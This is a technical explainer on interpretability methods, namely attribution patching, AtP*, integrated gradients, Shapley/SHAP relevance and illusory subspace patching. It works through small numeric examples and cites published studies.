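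That result is from 2023 and concerns one small model. More recent comparisons vary a great deal. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a correlation of 0.946 between estimated and measured effects in GR00T N1.7. In another model, π₀.₅, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction named in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the measured effect was negative.

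### AtP\* and its two corrections

Kramár and colleagues studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of false negatives, or components that matter but receive estimates near zero. Their improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each.

Saturated attention is one reason plain attribution patching can miss an effect. An attention score is the dot product of a query, from the position that receives information, and a key, from the position that supplies it. Plain attribution patching approximates everything after the query or key by a straight line, including the softmax. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the effect of those weights on the output. In the two-position example, if the output rises by 3 for each unit of attention weight, the plain estimate is about −0.003 and the AtP\* estimate is about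 −3.

Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia-12B with a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, using Beijing and China for contrast. The uncorrected method ranked many queries and keys far too low, often ones whose patching greatly changed the attention weights. The correction fixed most of these errors. It does not address saturation further downstream, because the method still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights.

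The other source of false negatives is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it indirectly through later components, as with the erasers discussed above. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is off by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To disrupt the cancellation, AtP\* recomputes the estimates with the gradient through one layer set to zero, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute values. Suppose a network has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by nine instead of ten, to allow for the component's own layer,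 which gives 0.12. This is close to the true 0.10 only by luck. The procedure is meant to keep the component high enough in the ranking for somebody to patch it.

The largest false negatives that this procedure corrected among neurons included two whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77, so cancellation is a plausible explanation for both. The procedure needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when effects are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

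### How large could a missed effect be?

Even AtP\* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024. Then they draw many random subsets of the remaining components, patch all the components in each subset together, and record the change in the output. For each remaining component, they compare the average change across subsets that include it with the average across subsets that don't.

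The rest is a form of the equivalence test described earlier, with a tolerance θ. The bound is the smallest θ for which every remaining component passes. More subsets give a tighter bound, unless a remaining component has a large effect, because the bound cannot fall much below the size of that effect.

This gives a much better basis for a null result than the estimates do, because it uses actual interventions. But it assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. If each subset includes each component with probability p, a component's interactions with the others bias its result by p times the sum of those interactions.

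That bias is useful when looking for redundancy. In the network y = min(1, A + B), let A = B = 1, the patched value be zero, and p = 0.1. When a subset includes A, the output falls by 1 only if the subset also includes B, so the average change is −0.1. When the subset excludes A, the output never changes. The procedure therefore assigns A an effect of −0.1, although patching A alone has no effect. With thousands of components, though, a signal this small could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

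### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a formula for the error of attribution patching. Let δ = a′ − a, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component, which describes how its gradient changes. Then

measured effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

For a component that is a single number, the first term of the error is half the second derivative times δ². The remainder is at most proportional to |δ|³, so the first term accounts for most of the error when δ is small. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate. They also divide its absolute value by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

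In the softmax example, the correction term of about −0.009 changes the estimate from −0.0009 to −0.01, still far from the true change of nearly −1, because the second derivative at s = 10 is almost as uninformative as the slope. But the correction is ten times as large as the original estimate, so the reliability score is 10 and the component's estimate is clearly suspect. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that moves from a to a′ in several steps and recomputes both derivatives at each one. With five steps, it gives an estimate of −0.86.

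A component on an exactly flat stretch is harder to deal with. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the correction is zero too. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero. This flags the component, but it also flags every component that truly has no effect.

The corrections were tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The name task is the one the name movers perform in GPT-2 small.

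| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, even five steps barely reduced the error. The table covers only components with large measured effects, so an error of 57% there means the corrected gradients still badly misjudge some of the components that matter most.

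Such errors can change how components rank. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the recommended threshold of 0.3 for flagging a component. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

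According to Zhang and Wang, correcting the gradient for one head on one prompt takes at least two backward passes. Patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Patching is therefore a better way to check a particular estimate than correcting the gradient.

### A few exact measurements

In a second paper from the same group, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) rely on patching instead. They observe that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons with both high and low estimates and add the median error to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons. They then use the remaining budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

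With 256 measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

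Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on earlier prompts can correct the estimate of a component's average effect on later ones. For factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

These savings are useful for estimating average effects accurately, but they do little to support a claim that one particular component is unused. On a single prompt, every unmeasured neuron receives the same shift, so the correction cannot identify a neuron whose estimate is wrongly near zero. Both versions also make many of their exact measurements on components with large estimates, and a component with saturated attention would have a small one. In the factual experiments, the measurements used to correct the averages covered only 13% to 18% of heads, and the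 other heads kept their original estimates.

### Integrated gradients

An older answer to saturation is to average the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. Sundararajan and colleagues developed this method, integrated gradients, to divide a network's output among its input features. One chooses a starting point x′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The credit for feature i is

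(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the line).

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the features' credits add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points is usually accurate enough. They advise checking that the credits add up to this difference.

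Suppose the inputs to the redundant network y = min(1, A + B) move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A and B rise together, and their sum reaches the cap halfway. The slope with respect to each component is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each. They therefore show that both components are involved, whereas the gradient test and the single-removal test class both as unused at (1, 1).

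The result depends on where the path starts.

| Starting point (A, B) | y at the start | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from (0, 1) amounts to removing only A, which has no effect, while starting from (0, 0) amounts to removing both and dividing their joint effect of 1 between them. The credit of 0.5 is therefore half the effect of removing both, even though removing A alone changes nothing.

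As with the silent filter, whether the idle unit in y = 1 + ReLU(A − 2) counts as involved at A = 1 depends on the baseline. With a baseline of A = 0, A receives a credit of 0. With a baseline of A = 3, the output falls from 2 to 1 along the path, and A receives −1.

The credit each feature gets also depends on the shape of the path. Raising A to 1 before changing B gives A all the credit, and the opposite order gives it all to B. Shapley values average over all such orders. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not make 0.5 a fact about what the network did.

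Zero credit does not show that a component is unused, either. If y = A², with A = 1 and a baseline of −1, the negative slopes between −1 and 0 cancel the positive slopes between 0 and 1, so the credit is 0. Yet setting A to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. When only one component changes, its credit always equals the effect of patching in the baseline value, so patching is an easier way to compute it.

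*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. But the paper warns that a baseline that never occurs, such as the average state of a complex system, may be a problem for a trained model. The same concern applies to language models. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each word's usual representation with zeros, an input that no text produces, though they report that it works well.

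*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adapts integrated gradients to connections inside a language model. The method runs the model on blends of the two prompts, averages the gradients from these runs, and multiplies the average by the difference in activation. This also avoids the problem with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because its gradient is non-zero on blended inputs. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, the blends lie on a straight line between the numerical representations of the two prompts, but the activations inside the model need not move in a straight line. The components' credits may therefore not add up to the change in the output.

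### What a near-zero gradient does show

A near-zero gradient shows that sufficiently small changes to the component would barely affect the output. How small they have to be depends on the curvature. In the two-position example, the second derivative of the attention weight never exceeds 0.097 in size, so changing the score by δ from s = 10 changes the weight by at most

0.000045 × |δ| + 0.0485 × δ².

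For δ = 0.1 this limit is about 0.0005, so the weight must stay almost the same. For δ = −20 it is over 19, which is uninformative because the weight can only lie between 0 and 1. In a large network, we usually don't know a limit on the curvature over the whole distance, so we can't predict from a near-zero gradient what an ablation or an ordinary patch would do.

Gradient-based estimates can still be useful as a first screen that takes little compute. A researcher might estimate every effect, recompute the attention weights exactly for queries and keys, and then patch the components with the largest estimates. That may be enough to find important components. To claim that one of the remaining components was unused, the researcher also has to patch it directly, or patch random subsets of components to bound the size of any effect the screen could have missed.

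## A classifier that gives an irrelevant feature the largest score

SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining classifiers, approximates Shapley values. These average a feature's effect over every order of changing the features, whereas integrated gradients follow a single path. Users often take a SHAP score of zero to mean that a feature did not matter. In 2023 Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began publishing small classifiers in which a feature that cannot affect a prediction gets the largest Shapley value, or the feature that determines the prediction gets a value of zero. One can work these cases out completely because the features are inputs to the classifier rather than components inside it.

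### Logical irrelevance

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four features, each either 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The input in question is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the tree outputs 0.

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

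If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are fixed at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of x₁. If any of the three is free, the output can change even if the other features stay fixed. For example, if we fix only x₁, x₂ and x₃, the output becomes 1 when x₄ is 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so x₁ is irrelevant.

One can also determine relevance by considering what would change the prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. Here, changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone is enough, and x₁ never has to change. Because input features do not influence one another, these minimal sets are also the actual causes of the prediction under Halpern's definition.

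As with the silent filter, zero ablation would miss all of this, because every feature is already 0.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. A payoff function v assigns a number to every group of players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and credit each with the change in payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

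score of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of players and the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. The scores add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty group. A player who never changes the payoff of any group scores zero.

Researchers explain a prediction by treating the features as players. The payoff of a set S of features is usually the classifier's average output over all inputs that match the actual input on those features. Marques-Silva and Huang assume that all 16 possible inputs are equally likely. The calculation for x₁ follows.

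| Other features already fixed | Average output before fixing x₁ | Average output after fixing x₁ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, because x₁ is equally likely to join first, second, third or last. The score of x₁ is therefore 11/64, or about 0.172. The same calculation gives −23/192, or about −0.120, for each of the other three features. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is the actual output, 0, minus the average output, 3/16. The irrelevant feature, x₁, has the largest score, both as a signed number and in absolute value.

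The last row shows that x₁ has no effect when the other features have their actual values. All of x₁'s score comes from the first three rows, where the averages include inputs such as (0, 0, 0, 1), on which x₁ decides the output. Fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the average by excluding inputs with x₁ = 1, for which the output is always 0. Sufficient sets also depend on other inputs, but there a feature counts only if it helps guarantee the prediction, and changing an average is not enough.

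This does not violate the guarantee about players who never change any payoff, because x₁ changes the payoff of most groups. The guarantee covers a feature that the classifier ignores on every input, which is irrelevant in Galles and Pearl's sense, but not a feature that merely has no role on this input. Users have relied on less careful wording. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which says that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives a contribution of 0.

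The score of x₁ is positive because x₁ = 0 favours an output of 1, and the other scores are negative because those features favour 0. A defender of Shapley values could appeal to this difference in sign, but Marques-Silva and Huang reject that defence because x₁ plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. They also find classifiers in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign.

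The defence is partly right, though. On a random input, learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, and the score reflects this. The mistake is to read the score as describing a single prediction. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider the objection that the two methods measure different kinds of importance. They reply that they cannot imagine a meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. But the effect on the average output seems to be one, as long as users know that the scores measure it.

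### How often the two notions conflict

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, on all 16 inputs each.

| Conflict | Share of classifiers with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
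| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

These comparisons of scores ignore sign. The example above is an extreme case, but milder conflicts are common. Huang and Marques-Silva studied two published decision trees and found that an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 19.7% of inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis and 16.8% of inputs to a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe. These figures treat every combination of features as equally likely, which is hardly true of patients' symptoms, so the rate on real cases could be quite different. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that larger classifiers can have the same problem by constructing examples with any number of features above a small minimum.

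### Both notions in the redundant network

The two notions agree for the redundant network y = min(1, A + B) when A = B = 1 and each unit can only be 0 or 1. Fixing either unit at 1 guarantees y = 1, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}. Both units are relevant because each belongs to one of these sets. Neither is necessary, because a necessary unit would belong to every minimal sufficient set.

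To compute Shapley values, we define a group's payoff as the output when the units outside it are set to zero. The payoff is 0 for the empty group and 1 for every other group. Whichever unit joins first gets all the credit, so each scores 0.5 on average, the same as with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. If we average over the possible values of the missing units instead of setting them to zero, the empty group has a payoff of 3/4 and each unit scores only 1/8.

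However, the scores do not show that the units are redundant. In the network y = (A + B)/2, each unit also scores 0.5 with zero as the replacement, yet removing either unit halves the output. The minimal sufficient sets distinguish the two networks, because in the second network only A and B together guarantee the output.

### Changing the payoff

Huang and Marques-Silva at first blamed the use of Shapley values in general. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) concluded that the formula was sound and the problem was the payoff function. In one of their examples, a model has two features, x₁ and x₂. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1.

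On the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet it scores zero, while the irrelevant x₂ scores 0.25. The average output over all inputs is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a change of 0.25. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and fixing x₁ afterwards lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes from fixing x₁ cancel, so its score is zero.

Their main correction gives a set of features a payoff of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the four-feature classifier, x₁ scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each, because a set becomes sufficient only when the last of those three joins. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this payoff a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work, which measured voters' power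 by how often they turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

A milder correction defines the payoff as the share of matching inputs that produce the same output as the actual input. It requires only a small change to the SHAP tool. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the correction can't fix the problem for classifiers that output only 0 or 1. In the four-feature example, the share of inputs with output 0 is one minus the average output, so every score changes sign but keeps its magnitude, and x₁ still has the largest score in magnitude.

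Other researchers have proposed alternatives. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) scores features directly from the minimal sufficient sets, without the Shapley formula. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, suggests further payoff functions to use in the formula.

For some classifiers, a fast algorithm can compute ordinary Shapley values exactly, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every case. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tool called nuSHAP that approximates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features is sufficient, so an insufficient set can pass if the sample contains no counterexample.

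They compared the top features chosen by nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranged from 0.00 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. The two rankings differ greatly on some datasets, but this comparison alone does not show which is better.

The corrected payoff still needs a tolerance when outputs are numbers. In the two-feature model, suppose we count outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. Fixing x₂ at 1 is now also sufficient, because the output can then only be 1 or 1.5. Both features become relevant, and each scores 0.5.

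### What a score can reveal about nearby inputs

A user may want to know something more practical, such as whether the output would change if one feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods cannot reliably answer such questions without further assumptions about the model. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

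- Complete: the scores add up to the output on this input minus the average output over a chosen baseline distribution.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that the method would give to its function alone.

Standard SHAP scores and integrated gradients meet both. The corrected scores do not, because they always add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline sometimes assigns the feature values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks normally satisfy this second assumption.

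Suppose the user has to decide whether the output rises with a feature near this input or ignores it, and sees only the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when that is correct, and specificity is the probability of answering "ignores" when that is correct, each calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for any rule based on the scores. Someone who never looks at the model and answers "rises" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which also add up to 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input.

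The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input without altering its behaviour nearby. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the model's current output minus its average output over the baseline, so such changes can give the score any desired value. The three models below have one feature, whose current value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Each model is linear between the listed points and keeps the same slope beyond 1.

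| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flat |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Rises with slope 5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |

P and Q have the same score, so no rule based on the score can distinguish them, even though only Q responds to small changes. P and R behave identically near 1 but have different scores. For models with several features, the proof uses functions that depend on only one of them. The two conditions then require that feature's score to equal the same difference as before.

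This worst-case result doesn't show whether scores are informative for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores predicted how the output responds when a feature changes by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images they were about as bad as the other methods.

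The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and in the table it gives slopes of 0, 5 and 0. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, running Q at 0.9 gives 0.5 instead of 1. They find that this direct evaluation can outperform more complex attribution methods. However, the correct answers in their experiments also came from running the model on 20 altered copies of each input, so direct evaluation could hardly fail there. In other cases, it can miss a narrow spike between the tested values. It is still the more sensible way to answer a question about specific changes, because it measures them.

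### From input features to internal components

If we cut a network after one layer, the later layers form a function whose inputs are that layer's activations. We can define sufficient sets and Shapley values for those activations as before, and the theorem applies if the later layers could be any of a rich enough class of functions. A researcher who has the weights knows which function it is and can run it. But a reader who sees only a table of complete and linear scores, like the user in the theorem, cannot safely conclude from a zero that the output is insensitive to a component.

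A set of components is sufficient if all the others can take any permitted values, in any combination, without changing the output. This is like applying the any-combination test to the others, except that their values need not lie between the real value and the replacement. For example, the idle unit, y = 1 + ReLU(A − 2) with A = 1, passes the any-combination test with a replacement of zero, but A is logically relevant if it is allowed to reach 3, because y is then 2.

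Choosing the permitted values is much harder for activations than for yes-or-no features. If we permit any number, nearly every component becomes relevant, because a large enough value in almost any neuron will disturb the output. We could instead permit only combinations that occur on recorded inputs, as nuSHAP does for input features. But two inputs rarely give a neuron exactly the same value, so fixing one neuron would usually leave only the original input. Each neuron would then be sufficient by itself, and all of them would count as relevant. To avoid this, we would also need to set a tolerance within which two activations count as equal.

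Shapley scores also depend on whether one component may respond to another, which can happen when they are in different layers. Let y = A + B, where B = 1 − A is a complete backup for A, and suppose A = 1 on this input, so B = 0. As before, a group's payoff is the output when the components outside it are set to zero. If B keeps its original value of 0 whenever it is in the group, A scores 1 and B scores 0. If B may respond when A is removed, each scores 0.5, as in the redundant network. The Shapley formula is the same in both calculations, so the researcher must decide whether backups may respond before using the scores to judge which component was used.

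## The dormant pathway: when an intervention makes an unused part matter

Redundancy and backups can make a component look unused when it produced the result. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by giving a component an effect it never has in a normal run. This can happen when researchers patch along a direction in activation space instead of replacing whole neurons or heads, because one direction can combine unrelated units.

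### Three units and one signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the units' values, then adds these up with the weights (0, 2, 1):

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first carries the same signal as the third, but its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2, but its value is 0 on every input.

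Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing its value never affects the output, as with h₁. They call a direction dormant if patching in the values it takes on other inputs has almost no effect, but setting it to some other value would have a large effect, as with h₂.

The original input is 1, and we patch in values from a run on the input 5. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we measure how far each run's activations extend along v, then add the difference times v to the original activations. Here v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The activations (1, 0, 1) extend 1/√2 along v, and (5, 0, 5) extend 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, which times v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

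| Patched part | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v has the same effect as patching the working unit for any two inputs x and x′, since the patched activations are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs. The patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, and the output weight doubles that half.

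Ablation gives the same misleading result. Removing the activations' projection onto v changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Under the single-removal test, v therefore counts as used, although h₁ and h₂ each count as unused.

### Rotating the basis

A basis is the set of directions used to describe the activations. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues describe the same network using three other perpendicular directions, including v.

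| Direction | Input weight | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | Disconnected |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | Working |
| d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1/√2 | √2 | Working |
| d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3/√6 | 0 | Disconnected |
| d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | Dormant |

In the rotated description, the signal enters d₁ with weight 1/√2 and leaves with weight √2, so y = x as before. The direction that looked illusory is now the working unit. The original working unit, h₃, is now a mixture of the disconnected d₂ and the dormant d₃, so patching it looks illusory. Both descriptions represent the same function and the same activations.

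Whether a part is unused therefore depends on how we divide the network into parts. Patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, yet the pair contains one direction that raises the output by 4 and another that lowers it by 4. The any-combination test has the same problem, since with a replacement value of zero, the set {h₁, h₂} counts as unused but the two diagonal directions in the same plane count as used.

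Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in this small network, but argue that the boundaries in a real transformer are more meaningful because attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. Turning an illusory direction inside an MLP into a working part would require mixing the MLP's activations with those of other components, which would make the explanation less principled.

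We could also choose the parts by a rule that ignores patching effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that carry little information about one another, and argues that this excludes the illusory division. In the three-unit network, the activation's components along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so the rule would reject that pair. But h₁ and h₃ are always equal too, so the rule would not separate them either. It would favour the single direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which contains all the variation, and would choose neither h₃ nor v.

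### A learned direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second and the name mover heads that use this signal. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Here the patch was meant to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has typically reversed.

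| Place of the patch | Learned direction | Connected part of that direction | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. The layer converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The second column of figures shows what happened when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. (No dimension of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they kept only the part that the name movers read.)

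These comparisons are also the checks they recommend:

- Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, be suspicious.
- Compare how strongly the disconnected and connected parts vary between the two kinds of input.
- Patch the whole component.
- Prefer the residual stream, since no earlier component can bypass a patch there by adding its output directly to the stream.
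- Find out which components write to the direction and which ones read it, instead of relying on the change in the output alone.

Other results suggest that such directions are easy to find. Makelov and colleagues found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the answers to factual questions, even though patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

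### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures a real signal will often have a disconnected part. They see this as a fact about the network's geometry.

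Their main evidence is that even the working unit fails the first check. The connected part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the full effect remains. The illusory direction keeps 40% under the same calculation, so it does better on this check than the working unit.

Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the connected part to length 1. In this example, rescaling removes the loss, although they say it would make the loss larger. The connected part of either direction becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the check accepts both directions. The check cannot distinguish them with or without rescaling, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. An MLP with 768 outputs does not have this limitation, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%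 in GPT-2 is more informative than the small example.

Wu and colleagues also question the 46.7% figure. The patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure records a drop of about 50% even though the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift is still large for one component, since three like it would reverse the answer. For the factual questions, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the answer it was trained to return.

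The two groups disagree less about the layer itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names.

An appendix to the reply explains the small network in another way. Let A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂. Then

y = h₃ + A − B,

which amounts to computing x as x + x − x. On the input 1, this is the cancelling network y = 1 + A − B from the first section. Patching along v changes A and leaves B alone, so the cancellation fails. One can say that h₁ is disconnected and h₂ dormant, or that A and B both carry the signal and cancel. Wu and colleagues regard both as correct descriptions of the network.

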